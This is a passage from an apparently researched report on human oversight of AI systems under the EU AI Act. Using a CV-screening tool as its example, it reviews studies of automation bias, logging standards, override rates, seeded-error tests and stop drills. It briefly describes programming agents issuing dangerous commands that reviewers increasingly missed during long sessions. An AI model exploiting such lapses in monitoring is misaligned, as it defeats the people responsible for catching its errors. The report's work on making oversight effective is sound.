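Anticipatory oversight is a philosophical proposal that the paper does not test on real agents. It also shares a weakness with the automatic kill switch, since nobody can write a rule for a situation they haven't thought of. Inspection can correct the agenda, but only after the first applicants have been harmed.

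These replies therefore only partly answer the objection. They work best in combination, with strict limits on what the agent can do, human approval for the few irreversible steps, and regular inspection of the rest. This works only if few steps are irreversible. If the recruitment agent has to reject a thousand people a day and the retailer has nobody to check the rejections, a stop button will not make the arrangement effective. The retailer should instead have the agent prepare the files and have its recruiters make the rejections.

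## How reliably do human overseers catch AI errors?

Human overseers miss many AI errors, even when they are experienced and know that the system can be wrong. In experiments, professionals given faulty computer advice did much worse than those given correct advice. Less is known about how often overseers fail at work. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most research on the subject is either conceptual or uses artificial checking tasks.

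### What did the first reviews find?

In 2022 Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan's Ford School, surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. Green concluded that people cannot do what these policies expect, and that the policies make faulty algorithms look acceptable. Green drew on earlier research and did not measure how often overseers fail.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, *Nature Human Behaviour*, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, each comparing people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together. In more than 95% of the combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, which resembles human-in-the-loop oversight.

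Hedges' g expresses differences in standard deviations, so that tasks with different scoring can be compared. Human-AI combinations did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.23). When people were better than the AI, the combination did better than either alone (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54).

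Two tasks from one of the experiments show the difference:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising fake hotel reviews | 55% correct | 73% correct | 69% correct |
| Identifying birds | 81% correct | 73% correct | 90% correct |

In both tasks the AI made 27 errors per hundred cases. After people made the final decisions, there were 10 errors per hundred in the bird task, so people removed 17 more than they added. In the hotel review task there were 31, so people added four more than they removed. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

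If this is right, the retailer should not assign oversight of its CV-screening tool to a trainee who has never hired anyone. But average accuracy is an incomplete measure of oversight. An overseer who adds a few small errors but prevents a disastrous one may be worth having, and the meta-analysis can't show how often that happens. Its experiments also date from 2020 to mid-2023, and their tasks may not represent how companies use AI.

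### Recruiters and bankers with discriminatory advice

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, ran an experiment unusually close to the CV tool. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first asked 528 people in Italy and Germany to add up numbers for five minutes and to play a game in which they could pay back borrowed money. They used the results to train models that predicted who would do well.

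The "generic" models used gender and nationality and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" models used neither. In summer 2023, 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking each chose between applicants in 12 pairs, with advice from a fair model, a generic model or no model. Their pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done. The researchers told those with the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

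The professionals followed the generic model as readily as the fair one. Without AI, they favoured women over men. The fair model removed this preference, while the generic model led them to discriminate against women. The generic model also led them to discriminate against Italians, and the fair model did not reduce bias by nationality.

Yet few participants followed the models blindly. Even when a model graded one applicant two points above the other, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues describe this as *algorithm aversion*, a reluctance to follow a computer's advice, rather than automation bias. Participants often overruled the models, but they did not overrule the discriminatory one more often. A company therefore cannot show that its recruiters correct a tool's errors just by reporting how often they overrule it.

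The researchers also conclude that participants overrode the fair model to suit their own preferences. Their data only partly support this, since participants' stated preferences did influence their choices, but no more with AI than without it.

The experiment has strengths as a test of oversight because it used experienced professionals, working models and real money. But choosing someone to do sums is very different from hiring a colleague, and no participant had to answer to a rejected applicant or a court. Most participants would also have earned more by following either model, so they had a reason to accept the generic model's advice.

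A laboratory experiment at the University of Washington had a similar result. HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports that participants saw five candidates, four of them equally qualified, and picked three to interview. Their choices mirrored the racial bias in the AI's suggestions. The team simulated the AI to control the amount of bias. Aylin Caliskan, the senior researcher, said that "getting access to real-world hiring data is almost impossible", which helps explain why so much of the evidence on recruitment comes from laboratories.

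### Doctors with faulty advice

Medical experiments measure missed errors more directly, because researchers can insert a wrong diagnosis and count how many doctors accept it. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. The system's first ten suggestions were correct, to make it credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

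| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

More experienced radiologists did better, but even the most experienced group misread more than half of the images that came with wrong suggestions. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a working AI system, but none did, so the experiment measures how people respond to advice labelled as AI.

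*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan of 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations. About 70% of the participants consulted the AI, according to NEJM Clinician.

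Doctors given error-free AI recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those given some faulty recommendations scored 73.3%, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The second group received faulty recommendations in only half of their cases. If they did as well as the first group on the other half, they scored about 28 points lower on the cases with errors.

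The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether faulty advice is worse than none. An experiment with 223 health professionals did make that comparison. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that wrong advice made them less accurate than they were at the start, while correct advice greatly improved their decisions.

*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* cites another study, in which 40 clinicians read knee scans and automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI help. This is a share of their errors, not of the scans, so it doesn't mean they accepted wrong advice almost half the time.

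The AI systems in these tests were wrong in a third or half of cases, which should put people on their guard. Overseers of a more accurate system might therefore catch an even smaller share of its errors. Doctors in a hospital, however, can examine the patient again, order another test or ask a colleague, and they have a much stronger reason to be careful than people taking part in a test.

One trial in real clinics is more encouraging. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared the notes of doctors who had help from a chatbot called PreA with those of doctors who did not. A classifier could barely distinguish the two sets, and diagnoses, tests and treatment plans did not differ significantly. The doctors evidently did not copy the chatbot's assessments wholesale. But the comparison doesn't show how many of the chatbot's errors they noticed, so it is weaker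 evidence about error-catching than the experiments with planted mistakes.

### Do overseers lose their skills?

An overseer who relies on a system for months may become worse at the work it does. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced AI that helps find adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues then studied the colonoscopies that doctors still performed without AI.

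Ynetnews' *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds* reports that doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%) before AI was introduced and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. HMP Global Learning Network reports a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points for the fall, so its size is quite uncertain.

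The study involved real doctors and patients, which makes it more realistic than most of the experiments. But it compares two periods, and something other than AI exposure may have changed between them. Exposure to AI was still associated with lower detection after the researchers accounted for patients' age and sex. It is also unclear whether the doctors lost skill or paid less attention when the AI was off.

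The study matters for oversight because an overseer needs the same skill to disagree with a system and to take over when it stops. However, the study did not test whether doctors catch the AI's errors.

### Why do overseers miss errors?

Automation bias leads people to make errors of commission, when they follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, when they miss a problem that the system did not flag (*Trusting the Tool*, 2026). Most of the medical experiments measure errors of commission. For the CV tool, omission may be the bigger problem, because nothing prompts a recruiter to look at a good applicant ranked 400th.

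**Rare errors** make oversight harder even for someone who stays alert. Suppose the CV tool is wrong about 2% of applicants, and a recruiter catches 70% of its errors but also wrongly changes 5% of its correct results. Among 1,000 applicants, the tool makes 20 errors, of which the recruiter corrects 14 and misses six. The recruiter also wrongly changes 49 of the 980 correct results, so the final list contains 55 errors, almost three times as many as the tool made alone.

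If the tool were wrong about 30% of applicants, the same recruiter would help a great deal. They would correct 210 of the 300 errors and spoil only 35 correct results, which leaves 125 errors. Overseers reduce the total number of errors only if

**error rate × share of errors caught > (1 − error rate) × share of correct results spoiled**

This arithmetic may partly explain why people do worse than a good AI when they make the final decision. It also gives overseers a reason to stop objecting. With the 2% tool, more than three-quarters of the recruiter's changes are mistakes, so a manager who reviews them may tell the recruiter to interfere less. One solution is for an objection to trigger a second reading instead of changing the result immediately, so that a mistaken objection takes some time but doesn't harm an applicant.

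Lapses in attention are a separate problem. In Anthropic's experiment with programming agents, dangerous commands were mixed with harmless ones, and testers caught fewer of the dangerous ones the longer a session went on.

Time pressure makes it tempting to accept an AI's output. Overseers often have many cases and little time, as Green pointed out in the *Financial Times* (reported by the Ford School, 2025). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels that they believed an AI had suggested. They were less likely to correct a wrong label when the correction took more effort. Requiring recruiters to write a long justification for each change to a ranking, while letting them accept it with one click, probably makes them less likely to correct errors too.

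**Anchoring** is the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. A recruiter who sees a score of 31 before opening a CV may read the CV looking for reasons to reject the applicant. According to the safety report, early interactions with a system also strongly shape how people use it later. Good early performance can therefore lead people to trust a tool too much, as the ten correct suggestions at the start of the mammography experiment may have done.

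Even a careful overseer can miss AI errors **without independent information** to check the output against. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to AI more as its output becomes harder to check. A recruiter can compare a CV with the text the tool extracted from it, but cannot easily check its prediction that a candidate will stay in the job for two years.

Overseers also need to find out later whether they were right. Participants in the Joint Research Centre's interviews complained that they got no such feedback. Feedback alone may not be enough, though. A commentary in The Parliament Magazine describes an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

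Overseers' own biases can reinforce those of the AI system. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, German professionals preferred German applicants and Italian professionals preferred Italians. If the tool favours the same group as the recruiter, the recruiter has no reason to find its ranking odd. In interviews, participants also said they would put their company's interests above their own view of fairness, and they were unwilling to challenge company guidelines. The retailer therefore can't assume that a recruiter will object to discrimination that seems to suit the company.

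### Which remedies help?

#### Explanations

Explanations are the remedy designers turn to most readily, but the results are mixed. Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations nor confidence scores significantly changed how well people and AI performed together. According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone.

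The form of an explanation matters. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 US radiologists each diagnosed 20 cases. Some worked alone, while the others received one of three kinds of output from GPT-4, which were a diagnosis with almost no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses, or step-by-step reasoning.

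Radiologists who saw the AI's reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI. The other two formats, a diagnosis with almost no explanation and a list of five possible diagnoses, did not significantly improve accuracy. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists find errors, but their figures on wrong advice don't clearly support this. When the AI was wrong, radiologists gave its diagnosis about 30% of the time with the reasoning, and 25% to 31% of the time with almost no explanation. With the list of five, they accepted the wrong first answer in 63% to 80% of cases.

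Part of the advantage came from better advice, since GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it gave its reasoning and in 75% when it gave a bare diagnosis. Reasoning still had an advantage in one analysis that adjusted for this difference, but it had no significant effect in another that included only the cases where all formats were equally right or wrong. The experiment therefore provides good evidence that reasoning can improve decisions, but only weak evidence that it helps people catch errors. It also suggests that lists may make the first answer more persuasive, even though they look balanced.

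A better interface can raise overseers' confidence more than their accuracy. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested an interface that showed a task's requirements and an AI agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but their final decisions were not meaningfully more accurate. A provider that only asks recruiters whether they like its new interface would probably count such a result as a success.

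#### Warnings and training

Warnings can help if they are specific. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three experiments on such warnings in a medical setting. In the first, some participants read how accurate the AI was, while others read the same information as a risk of error. Those who read about the risk followed fewer wrong suggestions. The software company could therefore write "wrong about 1 applicant in 20" in the CV tool instead of "95% accurate", at almost no cost.

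Warning overseers that an AI system may be wrong is a weak safeguard. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes research in which clinicians followed wrong advice on chest X-rays even after learning that the system was unreliable. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment knew that the generic model could lead them to discriminate, but they followed it as much as the fair one. These findings are a serious problem for anyone who reads Article 14(4)(b) as requiring only a notice about automation bias.

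The evidence on training is limited. All 44 doctors in the Pakistani trial had taken the 20-hour AI course, so the trial shows that this training is not enough but cannot show whether it helped. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found automation bias in 3.9% of cadets at West Point, the US Military Academy, and 9.0% of the general public. Military training may explain the difference, but cadets also differ from the public in age, education and many other ways.

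#### Judging first

According to research reviewed in *Trusting the Tool*, people rely less on an AI system if they have to decide before they see its answer. This is meant to counter anchoring, since the system's answer can't influence the overseer's first judgment. It also leaves a record of both judgments, which shows where they differ.

If the retailer's recruiters had to judge all 1,200 applications a day before seeing a score, the tool would save them no time. But they could do this for the daily random sample and for borderline applicants.

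#### A second opinion

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested two remedies together and found a clear benefit. In the trial, 72 doctors trained in AI assessed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate errors. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, based on the average of ratings by three other AI models.

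Doctors with the two aids scored 7.6 percentage points higher, although the confidence interval runs from 1.4 to 13.9. The trial can't show which aid caused the improvement. The traffic light seems more promising because it showed doctors which cases to doubt. But if all the models learned from similar data, they may make the same mistake, and a green light would then make a wrong answer look safer.

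None of these trials tested a second human reviewer, which Article 14(5) requires for remote biometric identification. Two reviewers who each catch 40% of errors would together catch 64% if their misses were independent, but the second would add nothing if both missed the same errors. Reviewers who see the same score are likely to miss some of the same errors, so the second reviewer should work without seeing it.

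#### Changing the task and the organisation

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that AI should do only the parts of a task at which it is clearly better, and leave the rest to people. With the CV tool, software might check for a forklift licence while recruiters judge whether someone would be good with customers. Only three of their 106 experiments tested such a division, and the average result of those three was positive but not statistically significant.

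*Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), from the Joint Research Centre's EU Policy Lab, recommends moving from reliance on individual overseers to a system that checks both the people and the AI. Overseers would get guidance on when to override and data on their own decisions and possible biases, and someone would monitor the outcomes. The Centre did not test these measures in its experiment, but they address problems that participants described. They would also suit a fault like the missing women with career gaps.

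### Does oversight make flawed systems look safe?

Critics argue that weak oversight can be worse than none, because it makes people trust a system they would otherwise question. Green warned that oversight policies let agencies adopt flawed algorithms and avoid responsibility for the harm. Human oversight is still popular with governments. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, describes a human in the loop as quickly becoming the default safeguard for AI in US government.

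Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, compare the phrase "human in the loop" to greenwashing. A supplier can use the phrase to reassure customers without saying what the person sees, when they can intervene, or whether they ever change a decision. The researchers advise readers to ask what effect the person has and what evidence there is for it.

M. C. Elish's *Moral crumple zones* describes how a human operator can take the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the technology and the company behind it. The term **moral crumple zone** comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

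Suppose a rejected applicant complains, and the retailer finds that a recruiter approved the ranking. The recruiter had thirty seconds for each CV and could not see that the tool had misread it. The retailer disciplines the recruiter but keeps the tool, so the next recruiter will have the same thirty seconds and see the same screen. The AI Act's fines apply to providers and deployers, not to an employee who oversees a system, but an employer can still blame its staff.

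This criticism is persuasive about oversight that exists mainly on paper, but less so as an argument against having overseers. Wilson and colleagues see prospects for combining the strengths of people and machines, and mainly ask for evidence. They go too far when they infer from the 2024 meta-analysis that better models may lead to poorer outcomes. The loss it found was relative to the AI alone. When the AI was better than people, people with AI still did much better than people without it (g = 0.74).

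The commentary in The Parliament Magazine argues that oversight does sometimes work, citing people who took over from self-driving cars in dangerous situations and child-welfare experts who corrected wrong advice from an algorithm. It concludes that the law should require tests of human oversight. Vaccaro and colleagues also deny that their results count against combining people and AI, and they call for research into combinations that work.

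In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, the professionals did not prevent the generic model's discrimination, but they followed its advice only weakly. If the model had decided alone, its strong preference for men would have affected every decision, so removing the people would probably have made the discrimination worse. The better response was to fix the model, as the fair version did for gender, and to give the overseers something they could realistically check.

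Sometimes a recruiter can't tell a good prediction from a bad one, even with enough time and a well-designed screen. Their approval then protects nobody, and the retailer should limit the tool to tasks that people can check, or not use it.

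## How can an organisation show that its oversight works?

An organisation can show that its oversight works by measuring how many errors its overseers catch, how quickly they intervene, and whether they can stop the system when they need to. Role descriptions, training certificates and written procedures show only that the oversight exists.

### Evidence of existence and evidence of effect

The retailer could show an authority that it assigned a recruiter to the CV-screening tool, sent them on a course and gave them a written procedure, even if that recruiter had never noticed an error.

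Compliance guides tend to concentrate on this first kind of evidence. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) turns the Act's requirements into a list of checks. Some are controls, such as documents and governance structures, and others are tests, which measure how a system behaves. Five of the seven checks on technical robustness are tests, but all seven on human oversight are controls. One of these confirms that an operator can take over at any time, but none measures whether the operator notices when they should.

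The Spanish agency AESIA lists 32 documents that can support a provider's or deployer's file on oversight, but the list has a similar gap. It includes a manual for the "forced error mode", which makes deliberate mistakes to test the people using the system, but no record of how those people did, so a company could complete the list without running the test.

A record that a person made a decision can be weak evidence of oversight. *Meaningful human involvement*, by the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), describes a hiring manager who weighs up one candidate's score, profile and answers, then rejects another with a click because the score is low. The second decision may involve no real human judgment. The ICO spoke with 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 and concluded that many were probably making solely automated decisions, often without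 realising it, according to Chambers and Partners' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*. UK law differs from EU law, but a click would also be poor evidence of effective oversight under Article 14.

### What goes in the file?

Neither the AI Act nor ISO/IEC 42001 prescribes a single file on oversight. For the CV tool, a useful one might contain:

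| Subject | Shows that oversight exists | Shows that it works |
|---|---|---|
| People | Names of overseers and deputies, and what each may do | Share of errors they catch, and how often they object wrongly |
| Training | Course material and attendance | Results on practice cases before and after the course |
| Procedure | Rules for flagged applications and escalation | What staff did on days with a backlog |
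| Interface | Specification and screenshots of each version | Tests of whether recruiters notice errors on that screen |
| Overrides | Written authority to change a ranking | Logged overrides, and a second reader's view of them |
| Stopping | Description of the stop button and the safe state | Drill records, with times and faults |
| Corrections | Procedure for dealing with failures | Errors found, their causes, and what changed |

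The software company holds most of the evidence about the interface, and the retailer holds most of it about its staff. Punzi and colleagues describe meeting the Act's technical requirements as only a first level of compliance, since full compliance also depends on organisational procedures suited to the sector. The two companies should therefore agree in their contract who will give what evidence to whom.

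A market surveillance authority reading the file is interested in one system, so it will want the test results for the version in use when an applicant complained. An ISO auditor is interested in the AI management system, and may pick one failed test from the file and ask what the retailer did about it. The auditor would also expect to see the Statement of Applicability and the records that support it.

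Test results also go out of date. Recruiters who caught most errors in version 4.2 may not do so in version 4.3 if the new version makes different errors or shows less of the CV. AESIA advises paying particular attention to training and oversight with each new version.

### What must the system log, and for how long?

Most evidence that oversight works depends on logs. Under the Act's main rule on logging, reproduced on Future of Life Institute's *Article 12* page, a high-risk system must be technically able to record events automatically over its lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and substantial modifications, support the provider's monitoring after sale, and let the deployer monitor the system in use. Like the other high-risk requirements, the rule applies to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027.

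FireTail, a security software vendor, holds in *Article 12 and the Logging Mandate* (2026) that neither a capture triggered by a person nor a scheduled export counts as "automatic" logging. Excluding captures triggered by a person fits the wording of the Act, but excluding scheduled exports is more doubtful as a general rule, because the draft international standard on logging treats scheduled checks as one form of logging.

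Two articles set the retention period:

- **Article 19** covers providers. They must keep logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, as the text on the Future of Life Institute's site confirms. Providers that are financial institutions keep them with the records that financial services law requires.
- **Article 26(6)** sets the same six-month minimum for deployers, again for logs under their control.

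Other EU or national law, particularly data protection law, can change how long logs must be kept. If the software company hosts the CV tool, the retailer may not control the logs, so it needs a contractual right to obtain them.

Keeping logs for six months may be too short for recruitment. Suppose a rejected applicant learns after eight months that other women returning from parental leave had the same experience. If both companies deleted their logs after six months, nobody can find out what the recruiter saw. Where harm is irreversible, the draft European standard on logging, prEN 18229-1, would require that logs be kept "until the harm can be identified and attributed". A company that wants to delete logs after six months should therefore be able to explain why any harm would be apparent by then.

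#### The two draft standards

prEN 18229-1 is intended to become a harmonised standard and draws on ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on AI system logging that is also unfinished. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, explains that the international standard supplies the technical specification and the European one connects it to the Act. In June 2026, Smith reported that ISO/IEC 24970 had reached its final draft and that prEN 18229-1 had gone out for comment. The planned publication dates for the European versions are 14 June and 30 May 2027, about six months before the logging duty starts to apply to Annex III systems.

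prEN 18229-1 defines traceability under Article 12 as the ability to reconstruct how the system was functioning, so that an authority or the provider can verify that it matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. This is an important limit for human oversight, because a log could meet the definition by showing exactly how the CV tool arrived at a score of 31 without recording whether a recruiter read the CV. Remote biometric identification is the only use for which Article 12 explicitly requires logs to identify the people who checked a result.

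The 2025 draft of ISO/IEC 24970 covers human actions more fully, making human oversight one of three kinds of trigger for a log entry and giving a user override as an example. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025) describes this trigger as interventions by users or operators. But a log of interventions leaves out the cases in which a recruiter accepted the tool's result, including any in which the recruiter missed an error.

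prEN 18229-1 offers a partial solution, because its definition of an event includes an expected change that does not happen. If nobody opens a flagged application before the deadline, the tool can log that as an event. The draft also has the provider keep reassessing which events to log. This would have helped with the career-gap fault, since nobody had reason to record career gaps until women started disappearing from the lists.

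### Which fields make a human decision reconstructible?

Someone investigating a decision months later needs to know what the recruiter saw, when they saw it, what they decided and why, and how long they took. For an applicant whose two-column CV the tool misread, the log might contain:

| Field | Example | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| What the screen showed | Score 31; "experience: 0 years"; tool version 4.2; screen version 7 | Whether the recruiter could have seen the error |
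| What else the recruiter opened | Original CV, both pages | Whether they checked the score against anything |
| When | Opened at 14:02, decided at 14:06 | Whether they acted before the rejection went out |
| Decision | Moved from place 400 to place 5 | How it differed from the tool's proposal |
| Reason | "Tool misread the columns" | Whether the reason fits the CV |
| Time and workload | Four minutes; 38th case that day | Whether they had a realistic chance to read it |

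A record of the score alone doesn't show what the recruiter saw. If the tool hid the extracted text behind a menu, the recruiter may have had no reason to doubt the score of 31. Saving a screenshot of every decision would show whether the text was visible, but it would also store a great deal of personal data. It is usually better to record the data and the version of the screen, so that the software company can recreate what the recruiter saw.

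The other material the recruiter opened, besides the score, also matters under the GDPR. On 23 July 2025 the Dutch Data Protection Authority published guidance on meaningful human intervention in automated decisions. The guidance requires assessors to consider all relevant factors beyond what the algorithm used, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*. A log showing that a recruiter opened only the score is therefore evidence against the retailer.

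Review times can show that a careful review was impossible, but not that one took place. Someone who approved 200 CVs in ten minutes spent an average of three seconds on each and cannot have read them. But a recruiter who kept a CV open for twelve minutes may have been away from their desk. A quick decision isn't necessarily careless either, since someone who rejected an applicant in twenty seconds may have noticed immediately that a legally required licence was missing.

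Asking recruiters for a reason only when they override the tool discourages overrides. The retailer could instead ask them to choose a reason from a short list whether they accept or override a result, and to give a full explanation for a small random sample of decisions.

### Why does an override rate prove so little?

The **override rate** is the share of the system's outputs that people change. It is easy to calculate and appears to measure active oversight.

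Suppose recruiters make 10,000 decisions on the CV tool's results and correctly override 200 of them. These figures fit very different situations:

| | Errors the tool made | Errors caught | Errors missed | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful recruiters, better tool | 200 | 200 | 0 | 100% |
| Less careful recruiters, worse tool | 500 | 200 | 300 | 40% |

Correct overrides make up 2% of decisions in both cases. To tell the cases apart, the retailer has to know how many errors the recruiters accepted.

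Override rates also include mistaken overrides, which can easily outnumber correct ones when a tool is rarely wrong. If recruiters correctly override 200 results out of 10,000 and wrongly override another 975, the override rate of almost 12% might impress an auditor, although five out of six overrides were mistakes. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment with recruiters and bankers, participants often overruled the AI, but they did so no more often when it discriminated than when it did not.

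Changes in the rate are equally ambiguous. If it falls from 4% to 1% after an update, the tool may have improved or the recruiters may have stopped checking its output.

The retailer can find missed errors by having a second person read a random sample of accepted results, without seeing the score or the first decision. In the first example, recruiters accepted 9,800 results. A random sample of 300 should contain no errors if the recruiters caught them all, and about nine if they missed 300. If the second reader finds none, the retailer can be 95% confident that at most about 1% of the accepted results, or 98, were wrong, and that the recruiters caught at least two-thirds of all errors.

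This depends on the second reader being right. The facts usually show whether someone misread a CV, but two careful recruiters may reasonably disagree about who would be good with customers, so the retailer should count such cases separately.

### Seeded-error tests

In a seeded-error test, an organisation puts known errors among ordinary cases and counts how many the overseers catch. Because it knows how many errors it added, it can calculate the detection rate directly.

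Suppose the retailer plants 60 errors and its recruiters catch 48, a detection rate of 80%. Because the sample is small, the 95% confidence interval, which is the range of true rates reasonably compatible with the result, is wide, from about 68% to 88%. If the retailer had decided beforehand that it needed a rate of at least 70%, this test would not show whether its recruiters met that standard. Halving the width of the interval takes roughly four times as many planted errors. If the recruiters caught 192 out of 240, for example, the interval would run from about 74% to 85%.

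The result also helps to estimate how many real errors recruiters missed. If they catch 80% of real errors too, their 200 correct overrides imply about 250 errors, of which they missed about 50. Across the interval, the number missed could be from about 27 to 94.

Recruiters can catch most planted errors overall and still miss many of one kind. Suppose 12 of the 60 planted errors concern career gaps, and the recruiters catch six of those and 42 of the other 48. The overall rate is still 80%, but the rate for career-gap errors, which matter most to women returning from parental leave, is only 50%. With only 12 cases, the confidence interval for that rate runs from about 25% to 75%, so the retailer should plant more career-gap errors before drawing conclusions.

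#### False alarms

A recruiter who objects to every result would catch all 60 errors. The test therefore has to include correct results too, and the report should give both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of correct results that the recruiter changed. For example, a recruiter who changes 24 of 240 correct results has a false-alarm rate of 10%. If the tool is fairly accurate, that rate may do more harm than a mediocre detection rate.

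#### Realism

Planted errors are often too easy to spot. Reviewers readily notice a warehouse manager with no warehouse experience, but they can miss it when the tool shortens a nine-year career to four years. The best test errors are probably the tool's own past mistakes, which the software company can collect from all its customers.

The frequency of errors in the test also matters, because recruiters will probably be more alert if one in five test cases is wrong but only one in forty is wrong at work. The retailer's reviewers read about 100 applications a day, so it could plant three wrong cases a day and reach 60 in four weeks. This would also test reviewers on Friday afternoons and busy days.

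#### Is it acceptable to plant errors in live work?

AESIA would allow the forced error mode only in test environments, because a planted error in a live system could lead to a real one. This is clearly right for the insulin pump in its guide, since a patient might inject a deliberately wrong dose if a doctor approved it.

For the CV tool, a test in a copy of the system is likely to overstate recruiters' normal performance, because they know it is a test and may take more care. A live test would be more realistic, but the retailer should never lower a real applicant's score to see whether anybody notices, because the applicant could miss out on a job if the recruiter didn't catch the change.

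Using fictional applicants reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it. A fictional applicant who reaches a shortlist may displace a real one, so the tool would have to remove the fictional applicant and restore the list before anyone acts on it. The test also takes up to half an hour a day that reviewers could spend on real applicants.

The retailer should therefore begin by testing its recruiters in a copy of the live system and comparing the results with second readings of real decisions. If the recruiters do much better in the copy, a live test with invented applicants may be worthwhile. The retailer should tell staff beforehand that it runs tests and how it will use the results, but it need not say on which days. Secret tests would probably catch more carelessness at first, but staff who discover them may stop reporting their own mistakes.

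### Testing for automation bias

The draft European standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, has a clause titled "Testing for automation bias". The table of contents published by DIN shows that the clause is less than a page long and comes directly after one on awareness of the bias. If the final version keeps the clause, providers that follow the standard will find it hard to treat a warning about the bias in the manual as enough.

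A seeded-error test needs a comparison group to measure automation bias, since people also make mistakes without a computer's advice. The software company could randomly divide recruiters into two groups and give both the same 60 good applicants, with misleadingly low scores for one group and no scores for the other. Suppose the group without scores wrongly rejects 12 applicants and the group with scores wrongly rejects 27. The advice then accounts for about 15 of the 27 mistakes, and raises the error rate by about 25 percentage points. The other 12 mistakes suggest that the CVs are hard to judge or that the recruiters need training in recruitment.

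The company can repeat the comparison after it changes the screen. If showing the original CV before the score reduces the difference from 25 points to 10, the company has evidence that the new design helps.

prEN 18229-3 is mainly for providers, so the software company would presumably run this test before selling the tool. The retailer should still test its own staff. Recruiters who do well in a quiet room with an hour to spare may do much worse with 75 CVs to read before the end of the day.

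### Stop drills

In a stop drill, staff respond to a simulated fault by halting the system and continuing the work by hand. The retailer should record when the alert went out, when somebody pressed the stop button, when the system sent its last automatic message and when recruiters began working without it.

Suppose the HR analyst reports an invented fault at 10:00. The recruiter stops the tool at 10:40, but a separate email system keeps sending test messages until 10:52. If the tool normally sends 100 rejections an hour, a real fault could have reached about 87 applicants after the alert. The retailer can compare this with the number of people it is prepared to contact and apologise to. Because 40 of those 52 minutes passed before the recruiter stopped the tool, a faster email system would help only a little.

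Drills should include the deputy and take place at inconvenient times. A run of successful drills proves less about reliability than managers may expect, because a procedure that fails 45% of the time would still pass five in a row about once in twenty attempts. Drills are more useful for finding particular faults, such as a deputy without a password. A file that records a failed drill, the repair and a successful repeat is therefore better evidence than one with a single perfect result.

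### Does logging reviewers become workplace surveillance?

A log that shows whether a recruiter read a CV also shows how fast they work, when they take breaks and how often they disagree with colleagues. An employer could use it to rank staff, justify a dismissal or blame a recruiter for a fault in the tool. Elish calls this last problem a moral crumple zone.

The objection is strong, and it concerns the quality of the evidence as well as the effect on staff. Recruiters who know that their manager rewards speed will read less, and those whose manager distrusts quick decisions will leave CVs open while they do something else. In both cases, the logged times are no longer evidence of how carefully anyone worked.

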